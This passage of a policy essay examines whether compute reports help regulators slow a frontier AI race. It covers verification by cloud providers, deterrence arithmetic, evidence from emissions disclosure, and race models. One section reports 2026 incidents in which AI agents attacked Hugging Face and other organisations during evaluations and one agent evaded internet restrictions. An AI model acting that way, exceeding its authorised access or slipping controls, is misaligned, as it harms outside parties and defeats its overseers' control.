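A provider would first confirm who the customer is. It would then use billing data and basic technical data, such as how many chips the customer has and how they are connected, to judge whether the work is large-scale training. It would estimate the compute used by multiplying the chips' speed by the time in use, or by measuring their activity more directly. Heim and colleagues consider this technically feasible without looking at a customer's code or data. However, the provider couldn't tell what data the customer trained on or whether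 it had tested the model for dangers.

The records are most useful for setting an upper limit on how much compute a customer could have used. If a customer rented enough chips for at most 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it can't have performed a run of 10^26 on them. If it rented enough for 10^27, it might have done one very large run, many small ones or a lot of work for users. Better classification would narrow the possibilities, but Heim and colleagues say it needs more work to be robust against deliberate deception. One provider's records cover only its own machines, so an authority would have to combine records from several providers.

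The evidence is more independent for some developers than for others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, mainly from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so the provider could keep a separate set of records. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own huge numbers of chips. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to this internal supply, but a company would then be vouching for its own laboratory. Even a separate provider may hold a large stake in its customer's success.

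In Europe, officials may also lack legal access to cloud providers' data. Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act gives them this access, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest a voluntary check, in which a developer asks its provider to confirm the declared figure. An honest developer would have some reason to do this if it wanted to reassure its rivals.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a stricter arrangement. The developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider would verify the notice before granting access to the chips. The check would therefore happen while the developer could still change its plans. The board considers this technically feasible but leaves aside the political obstacles, which are probably harder to overcome because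 all the countries with large data centres would need to take part.

### Looking for undeclared runs

An authority has a number to start from when it checks a declared figure, but to conclude that nobody has omitted a run, it must first find everyone able to carry one out.

Cloud providers could identify all customers with access to more than a set amount of compute. For privately owned chips, Erben and colleagues suggest mapping large clusters and their owners. Officials could begin with public statements, such as Meta's announcement that it was buying 350,000 H100s, then add data from mandatory disclosures and large chip sales. The revoked US order called for companies to report the location of any cluster above 10^20 FLOP per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. Satellite images and energy data could help find undeclared clusters, but Erben and colleagues would use such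 intrusive monitoring only as a last resort.

A map of AI hardware shows who could carry out a large run, but for frontier developers this is already well known. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. If they could all work on one run at 40% of peak speed, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 40 hours, so knowing how many chips OpenAI has does little to rule out an undeclared run. The map would help more with lesser-known developers, and there is a lot of hardware to examine beyond what the leading companies use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-equipped Western developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

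Any map of chips will miss some. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a report estimating that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. American and European officials could hardly assure a developer that no competitor in China was carrying out a large run.

Officials might also estimate the compute used to produce a released model from its performance. This requires only test results, but it is unreliable because developers' methods change. An estimate for GPT-5 based on GPT-4.5, for example, would have been too high. Erben and colleagues suggest treating unusually good performance as a reason to ask questions, and the method can't support much more than that. It also can't detect models that a company doesn't release.

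An employee can reveal such a model, or a false figure, without any monitoring equipment. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. SB 53 protects certain employees, while Kwon and Casper found no such protection in the RAISE Act. Officials can learn exactly where to look from a credible tip, but a lack of tips is weak evidence that nothing is hidden, because employees may not know about a run or may be afraid to report it.

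Chips that kept trustworthy records of their own work could eventually provide much stronger assurance. Erben and colleagues describe a proposal in which chips would log their activity, inspectors would check the logs, and the chips would be tracked from factory to data centre. The technology isn't ready, and rival states would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most optimistic experts think a system suitable for use between states could reach large-scale production in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic consider it impossible.

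## Whether being watched by an authority changes what a developer does

A developer that files a compute report knows that an official may read it. Even if the official can't fully check the figure, the developer can no longer count on a very large run going unnoticed. Whether it then holds back depends on how likely it thinks a bad reaction is, how much that reaction would harm it, and how much it expects to gain by racing.

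### When the expected loss outweighs the gain

Let G be the developer's gain from racing instead of pacing, q the probability that someone discovers the racing and reacts to it, and F the loss that the reaction causes. Racing stops paying when

qF > G

In the prisoner's dilemma in the opening section, the payoff from racing is exactly 1 higher than the payoff from pacing, whatever the rival does, so G is 1. Racing loses its advantage once qF reaches 1. A loss of 2 is enough if discovery is at least 50% likely, and a loss of 10 is enough if it is at least 10% likely. A loss of 0.8 is not enough even if discovery is certain.

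The effect of a reporting duty depends on how much it raises q, the chance of exposure. Suppose journalists, rivals and employees already give a developer a 30% chance of exposure, and a reporting duty raises this to 60%. The developer paces if its expected loss from exposure, q times F, is more than 1. If F is 2, the duty raises the expected loss from 0.6 to 1.2 and the developer switches to pacing. If F is 1.5, the expected loss rises only to 0.9 and the developer still races. If F is 4, the developer was already pacing before the duty. With these numbers, the duty changes the developer's choice only if F is between about 1.7 and 3.3.

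A report leads to a loss only if the developer reports truthfully, an official recognises from the report that the developer is rushing, and someone then acts. If these steps have probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%, q is only 9%, and F would have to exceed 11 in a game whose best outcome is worth 4. Perfect verification of the figures would raise q only to 10%, while doubling the chance that someone acts would raise it to 18%. Better checking therefore adds little when the authority rarely acts.

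### What a developer stands to lose

The legal penalties in force punish failures to report or to meet safety duties, but not speed itself. A developer that truthfully reports an enormous, hurried run avoids the penalty for not reporting. That penalty makes honest reports more likely and so raises q, but F has to come from another source.

The fines are also modest for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about 18 hours' revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, the threshold for SB 53's heavier duties. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or about 11 days' worth. A developer that expected to reach the market a month earlier by skipping tests might accept either fine, even if it were certain to pay. The European Commission can also withdraw a model from the market, which is a much stronger threat, but only in serious cases.

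Customers, investors and staff could impose larger losses. Customers can move to a competitor, investors can demand changes, and researchers can leave. But they can't react to what is in a confidential report unless it leaks or officials publish their findings.

Lawmakers are a partial exception. If officials see worrying reports, the government can write stricter rules without publishing anything about a particular company. A developer might slow down to avoid such rules, although the whole industry would benefit and only that developer would be at a disadvantage.

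### A race in which others may discover unsafe work

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a formal model of an AI race in which unsafe developers can be found out. Two developers each need to complete W rounds of work to win a final prize, B. In every round they also share a smaller market benefit, b, in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays a cost, c, for precautions each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed, s, so it finishes in W/s rounds.

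The unsafe developer takes two risks. With probability p_r, a disaster destroys everything it has earned. This probability applies to a developer that never takes precautions, and one that skips them half the time faces half the risk. In each round, there is also a probability p_fo that others discover the unsafe work, in which case customers reject the product and the developer gets no market benefit for that round.

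Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers that meet in pairs and tend to imitate those who earn more, then calculate which strategies become common. Each developer is always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means that it starts safe and then copies whatever its rival did in the previous round.

The length of the race largely decides whether discovery matters. Consider a developer whose rival is always safe. Its average payoffs per round are:

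safe: B/2W + b/2 − c

unsafe: (1 − p_r) × [sB/W + (1 − p_fo) × sb/(s + 1)]

The table shows the results of these formulas, and of the corresponding one for two unsafe developers, for values that Han and colleagues use: B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. The disaster risk is 40%.

| Average payoff per round | Short race (100 rounds) | Long race (1 million rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer, if both are safe | 51 | 1.005 |
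| Unsafe developer with a safe rival, never discovered | 91.4 | 1.45 |
| Unsafe developer with a safe rival, discovered every round | 90 | 0.01 |
| Each developer, if both are unsafe and never discovered | 46.2 | 1.20 |

In the short race, both developers would do better if both were safe, but either can gain a great deal by abandoning its precautions. Certain discovery barely changes this, because it removes only the small market benefit and leaves the prize untouched. The probability of discovery therefore drops out of the conditions that Han and colleagues derive for short races:

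both developers earn more if both are safe: p_r > 1 − 1/s

safe strategies tend to spread: p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two thresholds, unsafe behaviour spreads even though every developer would earn more if all were safe. When five developers compete in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because one unsafe competitor can take the prize from the others.

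Han and colleagues tried a harsher rule, under which a discovered developer also loses the market benefit in later rounds. This made no difference in short races. To deter developers there, the penalty would have to apply to the prize as well. If a discovered developer lost everything, the unsafe payoff in the table would be 91.4 × (1 − q), where q is now the chance of discovery over the whole race. This falls below the safe payoff of 51 once q exceeds about 44%.

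In the long race, the market benefit is almost the whole reward. A 31% chance of being caught in each round is enough to make unsafe work unprofitable against a safe rival. However, two unsafe developers would earn 1.20 each and two safe ones only 1.005, so monitoring that makes both safe leaves both worse off. Han and colleagues warn that regulators could slow worthwhile innovation in this way. If the disaster risk is 55% instead, two unsafe developers earn only 0.90 each, so monitoring helps both, and an 8% chance of being caught in each round is enough to keep a developer from abandoning its precautions.

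The warning about lost innovation depends on measuring welfare by the developers' average payoff, as Han and colleagues do. They examine disasters that also hurt rival developers, but not harm to people outside the race. Few members of the public would accept a project with a 40% chance of disaster because its developers earned slightly more on average. Counting harm to outsiders would make monitoring worthwhile at much lower levels of risk.

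The model's population also differs from frontier AI, where about a dozen companies plan ahead and know one another. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption that every developer is equally likely to compete with every other, and simulated networks in which a few developers have many competitors and most have only a few. Unsafe behaviour became less common under almost all conditions, and the results suggest that a regulator could influence the whole field through a well-connected minority. That would support a reporting requirement that covers only the largest developers. But the simulated populations had at least 100 members, so the finding may not hold for a dozen.

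Whether frontier AI resembles the short race or the long one depends on what developers believe. A company that expects to earn its money from a succession of products has a lot to lose each time customers turn away. Losing customers matters less to a company that expects whoever automates AI research first to gain a lasting lead, because it cares mostly about winning that lead. The threat of losing customers is therefore weakest for the companies with the strongest reason to race.

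### What mandatory disclosure did in other industries

Greenhouse gas rules provide a rare chance to separate the effect of an authority's knowledge from the effect of publication. From 2010, the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program required thousands of industrial sites to measure their emissions and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The threshold was most commonly 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. The first reports were due in September 2011 and the EPA published them in January 2012, so for a short time the regulator had figures that competitors and the public didn't.

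Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared greenhouse gas emissions at US sites from 2010 to 2013 with those at Canadian sites, where the government had already been publishing emissions data for years. This method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group affected by a new rule with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. After the US data were published, emissions at US sites fell by 7.9% relative to Canadian sites. Emissions per unit of output fell by about 7%, which suggests that companies did not cut emissions simply by producing less.

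Reporting to the EPA alone had no significant effect on emissions. Tomar had to estimate the sites' emissions for 2008 and 2009, which they had not measured, so the test could have missed a small effect. The private phase was also short, and sites knew that publication was coming. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that companies behave differently just because an official has their figures. The law allowed fines of up to $37,500 a day for failing to report or falsifying a report, but the EPA had not taken any enforcement action, and high emissions were not themselves a violation. A developer that reports its compute truthfully is in much the same position.

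The reductions seem to have come largely from companies comparing themselves with their peers. Sites whose published 2010 data showed they were carbon-intensive for their industry cut emissions more in 2012. Their 2011 figures, more recent but still unpublished, did not predict the cuts. The spread of emissions within industries also narrowed, by 20 to 31% depending on the measure.

Political pressure also contributed. Sites in states whose senators supported climate legislation cut their emissions by about 5% more than other sites, which is consistent with a fear of stricter laws. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from customers, investors or the general public.

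Power plants, which Tomar left out because they already had detailed reporting duties, responded similarly. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found that plants in the programme lowered their emission rates by 7% compared with plants outside it. They found a stronger effect at plants owned by publicly traded companies, and take this as a sign of pressure from shareholders or the public.

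The disclosed figures overstated this improvement. Yang and colleagues found that companies owning both covered and exempt plants moved emissions to the exempt ones, which lowered the disclosed total. At some small exempt plants, emissions rose by at least 25%, according to NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021).

A British law allows a different comparison, because it made companies disclose information that was already public. Since 2013, listed companies incorporated in the UK have had to state their total emissions in their annual reports. Large industrial sites already reported their emissions to a public European register, but anyone who wanted a company's total had to find its sites and add up the figures. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) added up these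 figures for 24 British companies and about 100 listed companies in other EU countries, using data from 2009 to 2018. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins.

The size of the British effect is uncertain, partly because the law affected so few companies. An earlier version of the paper by Downar and colleagues estimated a reduction of 14 to 18%. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019) studied the same law with different data in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* and estimated about 16%. They attribute the reduction to pressure from institutional investors, other stakeholders and competitors. All these estimates point to a reduction, but the largest is about twice the smallest.

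Mine safety offers a similar test. The Dodd-Frank Act, a US law of 2010, required companies to include accidents and safety citations at their mines in their financial filings. The companies had already been reporting these to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, and the records were public. Downar and colleagues report that Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) nevertheless found that safety improved at the affected companies' mines. Because the information was already available, the improvement probably came from putting it in front of investors and managers.

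These studies attribute nearly all of the measured change to publication or more prominent publication. Only Tomar's study separately tests the effect of an authority knowing what the public does not, and it finds no significant effect. This suggests that compute reports, which go to officials in confidence, may do little to change what developers do.

### Why a published compute figure might not have the same effect

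Publishing compute reports would not necessarily produce the reductions seen in other industries. Customers and investors generally dislike pollution and injuries, so a company gains by showing a lower figure. But many customers and investors would see a large training run as a sign of a strong developer, so a company might want to publish a higher figure. Publication would then reward the behaviour the authority hoped to discourage. A published record of skipped safety tests would be more like a record of mine accidents, since a company would gain by showing fewer of them.

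Comparison with peers could also lead AI developers to use more compute rather than less. A factory manager who finds that a competitor burns less fuel has a reason to burn less too, and may save money. The pressure to match others may be equally strong in AI, but a developer that finds a competitor training a larger model has a reason to enlarge its own run.

Restraint would probably also hurt an AI developer more than it hurt the British companies, which reduced emissions without a noticeable loss of profit, perhaps because they had cheap improvements available. A developer that delays its next model may lose customers and researchers to a rival that doesn't. Even if disclosure did reduce training compute or lengthen development by 8%, the effect on a race would be small, since an 8% delay to a 70-day training run is less than six days.

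The kind of shifting seen between power plants, by contrast, could easily happen in AI. A developer can keep its final run below a threshold by moving compute into work that the reported figure leaves out, such as experiments or internal use of existing models. As with the plants, the reported figure would fall by more than the activity that matters.

A broader reporting requirement would reduce this problem. If developers had to report their total compute for research and development, they could not lower the figure by moving work from one project to another, though they could still move work to a contractor or an affiliate.

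### The first year of SB 53

California's SB 53 shows that developers can feel only weakly watched while a new system takes shape. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. That purpose does not include slowing development. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims.

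Some of the choices that determine q were still open in November 2026, more than a year after the law passed. Singer and colleagues list among them which companies such policies should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They add that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A developer in 2026 therefore had good reason to expect that the state would not examine its filings closely.

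It is not known whether any developer has delayed, shrunk or moved a training run because of a reporting duty. A lack of known cases would be weak evidence that this has never happened, because developers keep their training schedules secret and the reports are confidential. To identify a delay, an outsider would need to know when the run took place and when it would have taken place without the law. If the developer instead added a month of tests, outsiders might not notice.

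Hearing of no delays would be only weak evidence that reporting duties have caused none. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the duties have and have not caused a delay somewhere, and that the public would hear about such a delay one time in ten. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate only from 50% to about 47%. Silence would be stronger evidence against long delays, because a company that lost months to a reporting rule would have a strong reason to complain to lawmakers.

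Researchers have also had little opportunity to observe an effect. SB 53 doesn't require notice of individual runs, so its first year is not strictly a test of compute reports. The US order did require this, but it lasted little more than a year, and the Commission has only recently been able to enforce the European duty.

If developers are avoiding a threshold, an unusual number of models might fall just below it. Outsiders could hardly detect this at present, because their compute estimates are too rough to show which side of the European threshold a model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls on. A single model near the threshold could also easily be a coincidence. An authority with exact figures for dozens of models could run a better test, but it would also need figures for models below the threshold, which developers don't have to report.

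### What made developers pause in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. Accounts of these pauses centre on models that had escaped their limits, not on the size of a training run.

In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

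Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the Anadolu Agency reported. The company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, covering other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that evaded internet restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites. Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits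 in internal tests.

A compute report would not have revealed any of these problems. In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely source. Official scrutiny may still have contributed to the pauses. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The companies had a reason to attribute their decisions to prudence rather than fear of liability, so their accounts can't rule out legal pressure.

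An incident can restrain a developer in a way that a compute report can't. It exposes the developer to blame, which raises both q and F. It is also direct evidence that the developer's systems are harder to control than it had believed. That makes racing look less attractive even if nobody is watching, so G falls. A compute report contains only what the developer already knows about its own run.

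## Whether knowing how far rivals have come makes a race safer

If an authority passed on what it learned from compute reports, rivals could find out roughly who is ahead and by how much. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) concluded from a formal model that the more AI teams know about one another's capabilities, the greater the danger of a disaster. Accurate information could still calm a race if a developer is hurrying because it overestimates its rivals.

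### A race that the highest score always wins

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and an upper limit, μ, and the team can't change it. It can choose only its safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions hold a team back, so

score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

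A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and avoids a disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins and avoids a disaster, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A bigger prize for being first works like higher enmity, since both widen the gap between winning and losing.

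The upper limit μ determines how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If μ is 0.5, that gain is larger than any possible difference in capability, so even the weakest team can win this way. If μ is 10, dropping precautions seldom decides the race.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile when

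s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, that is, when s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With more than two teams, Δ is the gap between the first and the second.

For example, suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader's capability is 0.8. If the follower's capability is 0.7, the lead is 0.1 and the leader's safety level is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A more careful leader would lose. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with a level just under 0.5 and get a payoff of about 0.5, instead of the 0.3 it would get by losing. If the follower's capability is only 0.4, the lead is 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%.

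### When more information raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare this with two conditions in which the teams know less. When each team knows only its own capability, it has to choose a safety level that suits all the rivals it might face. When teams don't know even their own capability, they all choose the same level. The winner's safety level in each condition, again with a maximum of 1, is:

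nobody's capability known: s = μ/(en)

only its own known: s = c/(en − e + 1)

everyone's known: s = Δ/e

When the leader in the example knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53, and the chance of disaster is 47%. If it learns that its rival is at 0.7, the risk rises to 80%. If it learns that its rival is at 0.4, the risk falls to 20%. Disclosure makes this race safer only if the lead is larger than about 0.27.

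Averaging over all possible pairs of teams gives the overall risk. The table shows the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two teams.

| Enmity | Upper limit of capability (μ) | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
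| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but no reporting rule could create it. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that teams were close to complete ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard it would be to build AI. Today's frontier developers know much more about what they can do, so sharing reports would move them from the fourth column of the table to the fifth.

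That move lowers the risk in the first two rows and doubles it where μ is 3. The paper's summary is therefore too strong in claiming that information increases the danger, though the main text includes the exceptions. With moderate enmity, a follower that sees it is behind gives up fairly easily, so a leader that knows the size of its lead can take more precautions. This helps most when capability matters little and teams that can't see their rivals' progress skip many precautions.

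When capability matters a lot, a team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if that capability is low. The more capable team wins, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak, which is rare. If the teams also know each other's capability, the race is dangerous whenever they are close, however capable they are, and this happens more often than both teams being weak.

Extra competitors make a close race more likely. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67% when everyone's capability is known. Frontier AI has about a dozen developers, and the leading models score almost the same on Epoch AI's index. Developers can already see this from released models, so reports could add only information about models that rivals are still training or keeping for internal use. If that information confirmed that the race was close,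 it would probably do little to encourage caution, based on the model.

The teams in the model choose only once, so it can't show what happens when rivals see each other's pace change over time, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) and *Racing to Ruin* (2026).

### When luck can decide the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score wins for certain, however small the margin. A tiny cut in safety can then decide the whole race, which is why close competition is so dangerous in their model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. Their two competitors are states developing a dangerous military technology, and they face the same choice between safety and speed, but the one with the lower score can still win by luck. The probability that a state wins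 is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is its score minus its rival's, and m is the race's decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10, and almost always if m is 100. As m grows without limit, the rule becomes Armstrong and colleagues' assumption.

The effect is easiest to see for two states that know they are exactly equal and choose the same safety level, s. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning is worth es more to it than losing, so the expected gain is mεes/4. The cost is ε/2, because the state would have won half the time anyway and would now run an extra risk of disaster when it did. The gain and the cost balance when

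s = 2/(me)

With an enmity of 0.5, both states take full precautions if m is 4 or less. Their safety level falls to 0.4 if m is 10 and to 0.04 if m is 100. Learning that a rival is equally advanced is therefore disastrous only when m is high, meaning that a small lead would settle the race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disclosure leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut back sharply on safety if they discover they are close. Disclosure makes the race more dangerous than keeping information private only when decisiveness is high, they find. When luck matters more, the benefit to states that are far apart outweighs the harm to those that are close. Disclosure can still help when decisiveness is high, since some rows of the table above show a benefit even where the highest score always wins.

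It is hard to say how decisive the frontier AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low decisiveness when developers have to search widely for an approach that works. Training a larger model with familiar methods is an example of the first case. But GPT-5 probably beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, so the developer with the largest training run can still lose to one that finds a better method.

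Both models also assume that disclosure shows capability exactly, whereas a compute report would give only a rough idea of it.

A large lead may also be less safe than these models suggest, because a competitor that is far behind might gamble on an untested system instead of giving up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to reduce its risks. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it finds that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Revealing even a large lead could therefore be dangerous between bitter rivals.

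### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines how people behave in such a race. Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each running a company, and in every round both chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice.

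Safe development moved a player's company forward one step, and Unsafe development moved it one and a half. In each round, players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

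A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% maximum therefore faced a 30% risk. Losers faced no risk, and one player's setback didn't harm the other. In both formal models, by contrast, a disaster hurts everyone.

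| Maximum setback risk | Participants in the main analysis | Average share of Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe play was significantly more common when the maximum risk was 10%, but the researchers added that treatment only after seeing how people behaved in the first two.

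The size of the prize may explain why the higher maximum made no difference. Against a rival that always played Safe, a player needed only one Unsafe choice to win all 100 units instead of sharing them. In a nine-round race, that choice carried a setback risk of at most 10%, in the harshest treatment.

The findings on rivalry come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after the registered predictions had failed. The clearest finding was that people responded to what their rival had just done. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that this association may not be causal, because each choice also depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race.

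The evidence on falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This association was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice. After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being further ahead was associated with higher odds of choosing Unsafe.

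The experiment can't show whether reports would make a race safer. Participants always saw their rival's previous choice, earnings, risk and progress, so there was no comparison group with less information. The researchers suggest that transparency and monitoring might reduce the pressure to copy unsafe behaviour, but they leave testing this to future experiments.

Still, the results give some reason to think the content of a disclosure matters. If developers copy one another as these participants seem to have done, they could become more cautious on learning of a rival's precautions and hastier on learning of a rushed run. A compute figure would be more likely to reveal the rushed run, since it contains no information about precautions. But companies with boards, lawyers and billions of dollars at stake may not behave like individuals playing for a bonus of a few pounds.

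### What happened in simulated races

Role-playing games allow secrecy, espionage and negotiation, which the experiment left out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams represent governments and technology companies in the United States and China. Each turn, they choose their research and other actions, some of which they can keep secret.

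Even when all research was public, the technology companies almost always ended up racing to advance as fast as they could. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from completing the most advanced AI. The attacker might have learned of the leader's progress from public research or from spying. Neither formal model includes this danger, because the follower in each can respond only by cutting its own precautions.

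Secrecy also caused trouble, as teams often promised caution in public and did the opposite in private. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, some teams usually broke the agreement. The game may have encouraged this, because the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it wanted to comply or defect.

The information gap that Gruetzemacher and colleagues emphasise is mainly between companies and governments. In their game, governments kept reacting to the previous generation of AI while companies were already working on the next. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think mandatory transparency could be critical here, even if only officials saw the information. But they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the gap is partly a result of the rules.

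This is weak evidence about real developers. The paper reports the impressions of three facilitators who helped design the game, decided the outcomes of many of the players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked in AI or were training to do so. The facilitators also did not systematically compare games in which research was open with games in which it was secret. The games are more useful for finding possibilities that a simple model omits, such as an attack by the runner-up, than for judging how likely those possibilities are.

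### The missile gap

Ignorance can also intensify a race. Suppose the leader in the earlier example thinks its rival is at 0.7 when it is at 0.4. The leader will choose a safety level of 0.2 and run an 80% risk of disaster, when with accurate information it would have run a 20% risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues see a similar effect in the Manhattan Project, in which the United States put speed ahead of safety partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got with its own atomic bomb.

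American fears of a "missile gap" in the late 1950s show how such a mistake can arise and what a government may do once it learns the truth. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile. A US intelligence estimate that December suggested the Soviets could have 100 such missiles within about a year of fielding the first few, and 500 a year or two later. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

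President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret spy flights, but he was unwilling to publish the evidence, so many members of Congress and the public kept believing in it. Confidential compute reports could leave developers in a similar position. Officials might know that a developer was further behind than its competitors feared, while those competitors still rushed to catch up.

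By September 1961, American satellites had photographed much more of the Soviet Union, and a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at only 10 to 25. The true number was probably about four. The United States was well ahead, but it kept building and had 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. Better information corrected the earlier overestimate but did not end the build-up, because the government wanted a large lead, and fear of being behind had been only one of its reasons for building.

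In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described how much stronger American nuclear forces were than Soviet ones. The Soviet Union began placing missiles in Cuba the following year, and historians often explain this partly as an attempt to make up for its weakness. If so, the side that was behind kept trying to catch up after its position became public.

A government that collects compute reports may likewise want its own country's developers to win. American officials might respond to evidence of a narrow lead over China by urging domestic companies to go faster. They would still have to guess how far Chinese developers have come, and could overestimate their progress, as earlier American officials overestimated the Soviet missile force.

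## How quickly a rival's speeding up is noticed

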